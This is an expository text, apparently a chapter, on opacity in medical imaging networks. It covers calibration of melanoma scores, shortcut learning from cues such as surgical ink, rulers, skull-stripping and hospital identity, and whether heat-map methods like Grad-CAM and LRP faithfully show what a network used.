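The arithmetic of a single filter is easy to translate into a description of this kind. The edge filter in the first section needed 144 multiplications to cover its patch, and together they detect vertical borders between light and dark. In a full network, each layer combines the results of the previous layer, and there may be no short description of what the combination responds to.

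### Secrecy, expertise and uncertainty

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which applies her scheme to medicine, calls them intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. A company that keeps its network's weights as a trade secret could end the concealment by publishing them. A doctor who cannot read code could take a course or ask an engineer. Cognitive mismatch would remain even then, because the network's calculation involves far more variables than people reason with and does not use their concepts.

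Burrell's distinction separates the opacity of a CNN from that of an MRI scanner. Physicists can explain how a scanner produces its image, so a clinician who can't explain it lacks only technical training, but no engineer can explain a CNN's answer in the same way. This difference weakens a common objection to mandatory explanations, which *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports, that clinicians rely on MRI scanners without being able to explain how they work. The objection still shows that doctors can responsibly use results they could not explain themselves. The philosopher Alex John London has made a similar comparison with drugs whose mechanism nobody knows.

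Opacity also differs from uncertainty about the diagnosis. The PanCan formula for lung nodules gave one cancerous nodule a low risk, but a doctor could see why. A CNN might correctly give the same nodule a score of 0.99 without anyone knowing which features raised the score.

### Definitions from philosophy

Much of the philosophical discussion goes back to Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter for justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

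This definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so better tools could make a network less opaque than it is now. It also leaves open which elements are relevant, which matters because an engineer can look up any of the weights but may not know any of the image features that the weights pick out.

Humphreys had earlier suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, disagrees. She accepts that, at least for smaller networks, a person could trace every artificial neuron's response to a new image and so predict how the network would classify it. That person would still not understand why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. Creel therefore separates three kinds of transparency, which can occur independently:

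| Kind of transparency | What a person knows | In a CNN that classifies moles |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The general rules that turn inputs into outputs | She knows the rules for training, but not the rules the network has learned |
| Structural | How the code carries out those rules | She knows the layers and the arithmetic, but not how they produce the learned rules |
| Run | What happened on one occasion, including the data and hardware | She can know this if the hospital keeps the image, software version and settings |

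Run transparency can matter even when the network is opaque. For example, Sybil's scores can change with the thickness of the CT slices, so a radiologist comparing two scores needs to know how each scan was made.

The gap in functional transparency is the main problem for clinicians. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that nothing about the training procedure is mysterious, and that students in a first machine learning course often program it themselves. Knowing how backpropagation lowers the loss does not tell them what the trained network uses to recognise melanoma.

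*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) calls the clinician's problem "inference opacity", a term from the philosopher Anders Søgaard, and attributes it to networks having more parameters than human short-term memory can hold. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the linear SVM that matched the CNNs on Alzheimer's scans also had far too many weights to remember, but its score was a simple sum and so not opaque in this way. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) makes a similar point about linear regression, in which each variable stands for something observed and the formula shows its effect directly.

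### One answer and the whole network

Someone may be able to explain one of a network's answers without understanding the network in general. Creel discusses LIME, a program that fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour around a single case. For a patient diagnosed with flu, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the main factors. The list describes the network's behaviour in cases close to that patient's, and could be quite different for the next patient. The network never builds the linear model that produces the list.

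In Creel's other example, Google researchers generated images that a network strongly associated with particular labels. The images for "dumbbell" included parts of arms, probably because the training photographs often showed someone lifting the weights. The images revealed something about how the network represented the category as a whole, but not why it had labelled any particular photograph a dumbbell.

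A developer deciding whether to release a skin-lesion network would want the general kind of knowledge, while a dermatologist needs an explanation of the score for the mole she is examining. The developer needs to fix a cue that affects many images before the network is used on patients.

### The dermatologist who cannot say how

An experienced dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance without being able to say how. By Humphreys' definition, her recognition is opaque to her. This complicates the usual contrast between doctors and networks. *Beyond the Black Box*, for example, contrasts a neurosurgeon who can give the reasons for advising against an operation with an AI system that cannot.

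A study at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York suggests that such impressions can be well founded (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023, *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*). The researchers asked dermatologists why they wanted to biopsy each of 603 lesions. For 124 lesions, the reasons included "ugly duckling", meaning that the mole stands out from the patient's others. Forty-five of these (36%) were melanomas, compared with 16% of all the lesions. The dermatologists could give several reasons for the same lesion, so the figures do not measure the value of the impression alone.

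Doctors can also give reasons after making a diagnosis. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* argues that medical professionals should be able to trace the steps of a diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. The dermatologist can look at the mole again and point to an uneven mesh, and a colleague can check whether it is there. Her reconstruction may not describe what prompted her judgement, but the colleague can still dispute it.

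It would therefore be unfair to reject a network merely because its workings are opaque, since how doctors reach a diagnosis is often opaque too. It is more reasonable to require that the network come with something clinicians can check, as they can check a lesion for the uneven mesh a dermatologist describes.

### The network with nothing to hide

Marchetti and colleagues tested ADAE, an open-source system that won a 2020 competition to detect melanoma. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a combination of 18 CNNs, each trained five times on different divisions of the data, for a total of 90 sets of weights. Four of the 18 also receive the patient's age and sex, the lesion's place on the body and the size of the image. The developers trained ADAE only on public images, and their code is also public.

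ADAE is open, and many engineers have the training to run it, but it is still opaque because they can't work out from its 90 sets of weights why a particular mole received its score. Its openness does let independent researchers test it. Marchetti's group found that it ranked lesions better than the dermatologists did, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.780, and Dominique's group found problems with its estimates of risk.

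### A mole that scores 0.82

Suppose a dermatologist examines a brown mole on a man's back. Its border is even, the dermatoscope shows a regular mesh, and the man hasn't noticed any change in it. She judges it benign, but a network gives it a melanoma score of 0.82.

| What she wants to know | Can she learn it from the number? |
|---|---|
| Does the network rank this mole as more suspicious than one scored 0.40? | Yes |
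| Is the score high enough for the system to flag the mole? | Yes, if she knows the threshold |
| Is the chance of melanoma 82%? | Only if the network is calibrated for patients like hers |
| Did the training images include this kind of lesion? | No |
| Which part or feature of the image raised the score? | No |
| Does the score reflect evidence she has already considered? | No |

A network can give a high score to a lesion of an unfamiliar type. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* describes a network trained to separate melanomas from benign moles. When researchers gave it actinic and seborrhoeic keratoses, which it had not been trained on, it classified them about as confidently as it classified melanomas.

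She also cannot assume that a score of 0.82 means an 82% probability unless the network is calibrated. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the scores rank the cases, and halving every score would leave that ranking unchanged. Researchers often check calibration by sorting cases into bins by score and comparing each bin's average score with the share of its cases the network got right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

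Developers can often reduce this error without retraining the network by using temperature scaling, which means dividing the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. In the first section, raw scores of 1 for melanoma, 3 for an ordinary mole and 0 for a seborrhoeic keratosis gave probabilities of 11%, 84% and 4%. Dividing the raw scores by 2 would give 23%, 63% and 14%. In *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026), temperature scaling reduced a transformer's calibration error from 5.2% to 0.9%. The scaling only makes the percentages more accurate and does not show which features produced them, although the paper describes the result as more interpretable.

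Calibration also depends on how common melanoma is. Suppose developers calibrated the network on a set of images, half of which were melanomas. A score of 0.82 would then mean odds of about 4.6 to 1 that a lesion is a melanoma. The same score would mean a probability of about 46% in Marchetti's study, where 16% of lesions were melanomas, and about 10% in the competition's test images, where 2.4% were. This assumes that melanomas and benign lesions look the same in each setting.

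Some scores are too high by design. *Multimodal classification of skin lesions based on lightweight gated low-rank hyper-fusion network* accepts a calibration error of 15% because its network was trained to avoid missing cancers. Dominique and colleagues found that ADAE misjudged the risk for at least one group of patients in each of two datasets, and that age was the patient characteristic most strongly linked to the errors. Their test counted even small deviations as errors, so it does not show how large the errors are.

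Doctors' estimates can be badly calibrated too. The dermatologists in Marchetti's study gave an average melanoma probability of 20% before they saw ADAE's score and 24% afterwards, although only 16% of the lesions were melanomas. Their AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the score helped them rank the lesions by risk but made their average estimate less accurate.

Even perfect calibration would not settle the disagreement over the mole. If the network were perfectly calibrated, about 82 of every 100 lesions scoring 0.82 would be melanomas. The dermatologist might find 85 of the 100 suspicious, including 80 of the melanomas, and judge the other 15 benign. Only two of those 15 would be melanomas, so the chance of melanoma when she disagreed with the network would be 13%. With a less skilled dermatologist it could be much higher. To know how far to trust the score when they disagree, she would need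 figures for such lesions or some way of checking what the score was based on.

### The argument for interpretable outputs

An interpretable output is anything shown beside the diagnosis that a clinician can compare with the image or the patient. If it showed that the 0.82 came from an ink mark, the dermatologist could disregard the score. If it pointed to a patch of blue-white haze that she had overlooked, she could look again. The argument for requiring such outputs has five premises:

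1. The clinician answers for the decision and so must be able to judge the output.
2. A network that is accurate on average may reach some answers through cues with no medical bearing.
3. Accuracy figures do not show which answers these are.
4. An interpretable output does show it.
5. A clinician who sees it catches the error.

Therefore, clinical use needs interpretable outputs that clinicians can check.

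The first premise is partly a moral and legal claim, so experiments alone cannot establish it. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* supports it by arguing that proper care includes being able to explain a diagnosis and a recommended treatment. The opposing view is that a clinician can use good judgement without an explanation, because the network's output is only part of her assessment. Laws, professional standards and the way doctors already use other tests are all relevant to this question. Autonomous use, in which no clinician judges the individual output, is relevant too.

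Researchers can test whether a network uses an irrelevant cue, such as an ink mark, by adding or removing the cue and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also test the network at hospitals where the cue is absent. There is reason to check, because ADAE takes image size as an input, and image size is a property of the picture rather than the lesion. This does not prove that using image size leads to wrong answers.

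The claim that accuracy figures do not show which diagnoses are wrong seems almost true by definition. ADAE's sensitivity of 96.8% in Marchetti's study, for example, does not identify which three of the 95 melanomas it missed. But more detailed figures can show where errors are likely. ADAE's specificity was 60% on skin without sun damage and 33% on skin with it, so a dermatologist has more reason to doubt a positive result on sun-damaged skin. The claim would also be weaker if networks could reliably detect their own doubtful cases, but in the stress tests, training a network with the option to abstain did not make it better at this.

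An interpretable output reveals the cue only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network actually used. Researchers can test faithfulness by training a network to rely on a planted cue, such as a coloured mark, and checking whether the explanation identifies it. A display that highlights the mole regardless of what the network used would be easy to compare with the photograph but would fail this test.

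Only studies of clinicians can show whether they catch a network's errors. Researchers should show some clinicians the network's answer alone and others the answer with an explanation, and include both right and wrong answers. They also need to count how often clinicians reject correct answers. For example, a network might respond to a ruler beside a mole that is a melanoma, and a dermatologist who dismissed the score for that reason could miss the cancer.

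Even if all five premises are true, the word "needs" in the conclusion is justified only if no other safeguard, such as a second reader or closer monitoring, would catch the errors as well.

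## Right answers from the wrong cues

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data but has no medical bearing on the disease. If dermatologists at one hospital circle suspicious moles in ink before photographing them, ink predicts melanoma in that hospital's pictures because it marks the moles that worried a doctor. A network can then lower its loss by responding to the ink.

People who argue for interpretable outputs assume that accurate networks sometimes rely on the wrong cues, and that accuracy figures do not show which answers depend on them. Researchers have tested both assumptions on images of skin, brains and chests.

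### Why the usual test rewards a shortcut

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 photographs of melanomas and 1,000 of ordinary moles, with ink in 600 of the melanoma pictures and 100 of the mole pictures. A program that diagnosed melanoma from the ink alone would have a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 90% and an accuracy of 75%. If researchers split the pictures at random into training and test sets, ink would appear in about the same proportions of melanomas and moles in both, so the program would also score about 75% on the test set. At a clinic that marks one in ten melanomas and one in ten moles, its sensitivity would fall to 10%. With equal numbers of melanomas and moles, its accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

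A real network would combine the ink with features of the lesion, which makes the problem harder to notice. One network might use only the lesion and classify 85% of pictures correctly at both the hospital and the clinic. Another might also use the ink and classify 90% correctly at the hospital but only 80% at the clinic. Developers who have only the hospital's pictures would choose the network that uses ink.

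Splitting the data by patient guards against data leakage, but a network can still learn the wrong cues because the same doctors and machines produced both the training and test sets. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists cues that earlier studies of medical networks had identified, including scanner type, text markers on X-rays, chest drains and surgical ink.

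### Rulers and ink on the skin

In 2018 Narla and colleagues, from the Stanford group behind Esteva's network, reported that their algorithm was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers were more common in pictures of cancers. The researchers reported this in a short commentary and did not measure how much a ruler raised the malignancy score.

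Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, ran a controlled experiment on how surgical ink affects a CNN's diagnoses. The CNN had European approval as a medical device, and its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with gentian violet, a dye surgeons use to mark skin. They then cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

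| Pictures of the same 130 lesions | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The moles were the same in each set, so at least 41 of the 58 false alarms in the inked pictures came from adding the ink. The AUC hardly reflects this because it compares inked melanomas with inked moles. The ink raised the scores of both, so their ranking changed much less than the scores did. A clinic with a fixed threshold would have flagged more than half of its harmless moles if they were inked.

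Cropped pictures gave better results than the original pictures without ink. The surrounding skin, or the size of the lesion in the frame, may therefore have influenced the score even without ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network came to associate ink with melanoma because markings were more common in the melanoma pictures used for training. They recommend keeping ink out of any picture meant for a CNN.

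Some later researchers have kept inked pictures. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* included them on the grounds that every lesion in the study needed removal and none was benign. But the paper concedes that doctors may be more likely to outline thick, suspicious melanomas. If so, the ink could help a network distinguish invasive melanomas from early ones.

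### The outline of the brain

Researchers who train networks on brain scans usually use software to remove the skull and other surrounding tissue, a step called skull-stripping. This keeps the network from using features outside the brain, but *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) suggests that skull-stripping itself can give the network a new cue.

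The researchers took 990 MRI scans from 159 Alzheimer's patients in ADNI and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched for age and sex. They kept all of a person's scans in the same set and used software to warp every brain image towards a standard template. They trained a small three-dimensional CNN on eight versions of the scans, up to 30 times on each.

Half of the versions showed the whole head and half only the stripped brain. Within each half, one version kept the normal shades of grey. In the other three, every voxel brighter than a threshold (13.75%, 27.5% or 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter) became white and the rest black. Thresholding removed the contrast between grey and white matter but kept the shape. At the lowest threshold, a stripped scan is little more than a filled-in outline of the brain. The higher thresholds also show the fluid-filled ventricles and, at 41.25%,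 the area around the hippocampus.

The researchers also tested the networks on Austrian scans of 178 patients and 304 healthy people. The table gives average accuracy:

| Version of the scan | ADNI, whole head | ADNI, stripped | Austria, whole head | Austria, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | about 63% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
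| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

On ADNI, skull stripping raised the accuracy for greyscale scans by ten percentage points. Reducing the stripped scans to black and white at the highest threshold did not change the average accuracy, so the network did not need the contrast between grey and white matter. Accuracy varied widely between training runs, from about 74% to 88% for the stripped greyscale scans.

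Tinauer and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning. They think stripping creates a sharp artificial edge, which the network uses instead of subtler changes in the tissue. Their heat maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, placed most of the relevance at the edge of the brain. On most measures, the maps for grey stripped scans were most similar to those for the lowest threshold, where little but the outline remains. They compare the network to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people.

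The brain's outline may be a crude sign of Alzheimer's disease rather than a shortcut, because the disease shrinks the brain. The researchers chose their thresholds to preserve visible patterns of shrinkage, and they acknowledge that brain volume is an established marker. Doctors already measure it with programs such as NeuroQuant. Whole-head scans at the highest threshold also gave 78.0% accuracy without stripping, so a network can achieve most of its accuracy from shape without the artificial edge.

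The Austrian results somewhat support the researchers' view. Any real shrinkage should be present in Austrian patients too, but stripping improved accuracy on their grey scans by less than one point. At the lowest threshold, where the outline matters most, it added about 15 points on ADNI and only six in Austria.

However, stripping also shifted the measured brain volumes in the Austrian scans relative to ADNI, so a network that had learned to detect shrinkage might have applied the wrong cut-off. An AUC would normally show whether the network still ranked the scans correctly, but the AUCs in the paper match the average of sensitivity and specificity almost exactly, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from the network's yes-or-no answers. The Austrian patients and healthy people also came from separate studies. The outline probably reflects both the disease and the software,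 and accuracy on ADNI cannot show how much each contributes.

Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, found that networks used brain shape to classify scans from different databases even when shape had no clinical relevance. Warping the scans so that the brain outlines matched removed the effect. Tinauer's group also warped its scans, but the outline remained informative, so whether warping works may depend on how closely the software aligns the edges.

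*Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study by the same group, shows how two networks can reach similar accuracy in different ways. It used a type of MRI sensitive to iron, which often builds up in the basal ganglia, deep inside the brain, in Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy was 64.2% without skull stripping and 77.0% with it. A third network received unstripped scans, but its training penalised it for using anything outside the brain, and it reached 75.9%. A hospital could not tell from the accuracy figures how the last two networks differed, but heat maps suggested that the one trained on stripped scans relied more on the brain's outline and volume, while the penalised network relied more on the basal ganglia.

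### Sex and race in brain scans

A network can also use cues that no radiologist would notice. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) first trained networks to identify a person's sex or race from a brain scan with the skull removed from the image. On the ADNI dataset, a CNN identified sex with F1 scores of 0.91 for women and 0.93 for men. (F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect.) For race, the scores were 0.98 for white participants and 0.77 for Black participants, but the test set included only 17 Black participants.

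The researchers then tested whether this information could affect a diagnosis of Alzheimer's. They skewed the training data so that, for example, most of the patients were women and most of the healthy people were men, and reversed the pattern in the test data. The networks performed worse than those whose training and test data had similar proportions of each sex, especially at recognising Alzheimer's patients. Skewing the data by race reduced performance less, but there were too few Black participants to create an equally strong imbalance, so the evidence on race is weaker.

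A drop of this kind does not prove that the network used sex as a shortcut, because if most of the patients in training were women, it might have learned how Alzheimer's looks in women. Achara and colleagues compared the brain regions that became more important after skewed training with those that mattered for identifying sex. For the CNN, the rank correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 on the two sex-skewed datasets, where 1 means the same order. But both rankings were measured against the same baseline network, which creates some correlation automatically. A test that allowed for this was significant for only one of the two datasets.

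The experiment shows that skewed data can produce biased diagnoses, but not that published networks have this fault. A network may contain information about sex without using it in its diagnoses.

Inspecting the heat maps by eye did not reveal the problem. Achara's group had difficulty finding common patterns in them and had to rank the brain regions across the whole test set. When a network responds to ink, a doctor can at least see that the heat map highlights something other than the mole. But if a map highlights part of the temporal lobe, she cannot tell whether the network was responding to shrinkage or to the patient's sex.

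### Which hospital took the X-ray

The best-known example from chest imaging is a 2018 study of pneumonia by Zech and colleagues, who used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

A CNN trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the higher figure could have come from identifying the hospital. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, while about eight in ten of the other X-rays came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one would give an AUC of 0.861. A CNN could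 easily learn to do this, since one trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time.

The researchers then varied how common pneumonia was at the two training hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When one training hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the network's score on new X-rays from those hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana fell. The researchers could not identify every feature that distinguished the hospitals.

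Later work found similar problems. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on differences between image collections and did much worse at new hospitals. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had reported another kind of shortcut in 2020. Their network detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with an AUC of 0.87, but many of the patients already had a chest drain, which is the treatment for the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, where a diagnosis is most needed.

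### Altered images that flip the answer

Winkler's group already suspected ink, and other researchers can run the same kind of experiment for any cue they think of. To look for cues nobody has thought of, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, used a program that generates images. From a picture of a lesion, it produces two realistic variants, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. The researchers trained the program to avoid changes that did not affect the classifier's output, so if the malignant variant has darker pigment and more brown spots on the surrounding skin, both features probably influence the classifier.

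They audited five classifiers, including a reproduction of Esteva's network, two phone apps, and a network modelled on the competition winner ADAE. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of pairs of variants without knowing which one the classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. Three of the classifiers responded to an irregular pigment network in dermoscopic images, another feature that dermatologists use. But the classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends on the camera and lighting, so using it is clearly a shortcut. The surrounding skin is more ambiguous because it can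 show sun damage, which increases the risk of melanoma.

This method is also limited to cues that the program can draw and the dermatologists can see. They might miss a slight change in colour even if it had a large effect on the score. DeGrave and colleagues therefore treat the number of times a feature appears as only a rough guide to its importance.

Sobieski and colleagues used a similar approach in the study that found Sybil reacting to meaningless artefacts. They edited nodules in real CT scans with a generative model and measured how the risk score changed. Sybil often distinguished malignant from benign nodules much as a radiologist would. Its external tests had not revealed that it reacted to artefacts.

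### What external tests catch

An external test can expose a shortcut if the cue is less closely linked to the disease at the new site. The Indiana X-rays exposed one in the pneumonia network. DeGrave's group tested the five skin classifiers on the diverse collection of images that Daneshjou and colleagues had assembled, which none of the classifiers had seen in training, and none performed satisfactorily. The test did not show why, because the collection contains more dark skin and more rare diseases as well as different photographs. The group needed the generated images to find out which features mattered.

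Testing a network at other hospitals may not reveal a shortcut that comes from a practice the hospitals share. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, and dermatologists in many countries mark suspicious moles. A network that relied on drains could have a high AUC at ten hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients at all of them. To detect the problem, researchers would have to report results separately for patients with and without a drain, so they would already have to suspect the cue.

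| Cue | How researchers found it | Would an external test reveal it? | Can a clinician see the cue in one image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ink | Photographed the same lesions with and without ink | Only if the new clinic marks lesions differently | Yes |
| Chest drain | Compared results with and without drains | Probably not, unless results are reported separately | Yes |
| Hospital | Tested the network at another hospital | Yes | Rarely |
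| Brain outline | Removed other information from the scans | Partly, as in the Austrian test | Yes, but not whether it reflects disease or software |
| Patient's sex | Deliberately skewed the training data | Only if sex and disease are linked differently there | No |
| Colour balance | Generated variants that changed the answer | It may show a drop in accuracy, but not the cause | Sometimes |

The evidence for the second premise is therefore strong. Networks with high average accuracy, including an approved medical device, have responded to medically irrelevant cues. The third premise also holds when accuracy is reported as a single overall figure, but separate figures for inked moles or patients without drains can show where errors are concentrated.

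Researchers found these shortcuts by comparing many images or by changing an image and running the network again, and no clinician discovered one by reading a single case. This is partly because researchers design studies to look for general patterns, and a doctor who notices an odd result in her clinic is unlikely to publish it. But a single case also gives her little evidence of a shortcut. If an inked mole scores 0.82, she can see the ink, but she can't tell what the mole would have scored without it unless she has a second picture.

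Once an audit has identified a visible cue, clinicians may not need an explanation for each image. They can follow Winkler's advice and photograph the mole before marking it. Stanford HAI's account of DeGrave's audit quotes the view that such findings also give developers "the chance to correct the problem". Neither remedy helps with cues that audits have not yet found.

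## Heat maps and whether they show what the network used

Heat maps are the most common kind of explanation in medical imaging, partly because developers can add one to almost any trained CNN without changing the network. If a heat map highlights a ruler beside a mole, the dermatologist has a reason to discount the network's score, even if no audit has tested the network for rulers. But this warning is reliable only if the map is faithful, meaning that it marks what the network used.

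Researchers have invented many ways of making heat maps. Two methods can mark different parts of the same image for the same network because they calculate different things.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion is the simplest method. The program covers a small square of the image, runs the network again and records how far the score falls:

importance of a square = score for the original image − score with the square covered

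Suppose the mole's score falls from 0.82 to 0.50 when the program covers the ruler, and to 0.75 when it covers part of the mole's border. The ruler then has an importance of 0.32, and that part of the border 0.07. The program repeats this across the whole image. A 300×300 photograph divided into squares of 15×15 pixels needs 400 extra runs. A CT scan of 300 slices at 512×512 pixels, divided into cubes of 16 voxels a side, needs more than 19,000.

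Occlusion measures the effect of a real change to the image, but a grey square on skin looks like nothing in the training data, so the network may respond to the square itself. The method can also miss duplicated evidence. If a lesion has two patches of blue-white haze and either is enough for a high score, covering one of them barely changes the score, so neither patch shows up on the map.

### Gradients and SmoothGrad

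Backpropagation, which developers use to train the network, can also calculate how much the class score s would change if each pixel xᵢ changed slightly. This gives the plain gradient map:

importance of pixel i = ∂s/∂xᵢ

If the gradient at a pixel is 0.002, making that pixel one unit brighter would raise the score by about 0.002. The program needs only one backward pass to compute the gradient at every pixel in the image.

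The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed. Suppose a network's melanoma score rises with the amount of blue-white haze until haze covers a tenth of the lesion, and then stays level. If haze covers a fifth of the lesion, the gradient is zero, even though the score would be much lower without the haze. Plain gradient maps also tend to look speckled, because the gradient can vary sharply between neighbouring pixels.

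SmoothGrad reduces the speckle. The program makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, calculates the gradient for every copy and takes the average:

importance of pixel i = (1/n) × [∂s/∂xᵢ for copy 1 + … + ∂s/∂xᵢ for copy n]

If three noisy copies of an image give gradients of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 at one pixel, the average is 0.5. If they give 0.8, −0.7 and −0.1 at another, the average is 0 and the pixel disappears from the map. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, but averages it over similar images.

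Another variant, input × gradient, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. For the linear SVM that matched the CNNs on Alzheimer's scans, this gives exactly how much each voxel added to the score. For a CNN the result is approximate, because the gradient changes from image to image.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The program first calculates a weight αₖ for each feature map Aₖ, which is the average gradient of the class score over all positions in that map. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative values with zero:

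heat map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Take a melanoma score and a layer with just two feature maps, each 2×2:

```
map 1         map 2          weighted sum     after clipping
2  0          0  3           1.0  -0.6        1.0  0
1  0          0  1           0.5  -0.2        0.5  0
weight 0.5    weight -0.2
```

In the top left corner the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 0 = 1, and in the top right it is 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6. The finished map marks the left side of the image, most strongly at the top. The program then enlarges the map and lays it over the photograph.

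The top right corner counted against melanoma, perhaps because the mole has a regular mesh there. After clipping, the corner looks the same as an area with no influence, so the dermatologist cannot see that it counted against melanoma.

The enlarged map is also blurry. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a CNN that reduces a 320×320-pixel chest X-ray to 10×10 feature maps. Each cell of the heat map therefore stands for a block of 32×32 pixels, which is too coarse to outline a small nodule.

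Chapagai and colleagues also point out that the map and the score are mathematically linked. Many CNNs end by averaging each feature map and passing the averages through a single linear layer. In such a network, the cells of the unclipped Grad-CAM map add up to the raw class score minus a constant. In the example they add up to 0.7. The map spreads the score over the image, so it is not an independent check on whether the score is right.

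### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the basic rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance assigned to unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, which is the value of unit i multiplied by the weight between them. Each unit passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

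When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the shares can become much larger than the amount being divided. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, the divisor is only 0.1, and a value of 0.6 is split into shares of 18 and −17.4. Researchers have therefore devised other rules. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the divisor. The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions. The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, and a common version doubles the positive shares and subtracts the negative ones.

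These choices affect the map. If the contributions are 3 and −1, the basic rule splits a relevance of 0.6 into 0.9 and −0.3. The z-plus rule gives 0.6 and 0, and the common alpha-beta rule gives 1.2 and −0.6. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that under some rules, an input with no effect on the score can still receive relevance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) advises researchers to report which rules they used and to compare LRP maps with those from other methods.

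### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A heat map is plausible if it marks what a clinician would expect, whether or not it is faithful to what the network used. If a network gives a mole a high score because of a ruler in the photo, a faithful map will mark the ruler, which will look wrong to a dermatologist. A map that marks the mole instead will look right but hide the network's reliance on the ruler.

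A reader cannot separate the two properties just by looking at a map. If the map highlights skin far from the mole, either the network used that skin or the method put the mark in the wrong place. If it highlights the mole, the network may have used the mole, or the method may tend to mark large dark objects. Sybil's attention map is mildly ambiguous in this way because its developers trained it to concentrate on the boxes radiologists drew.

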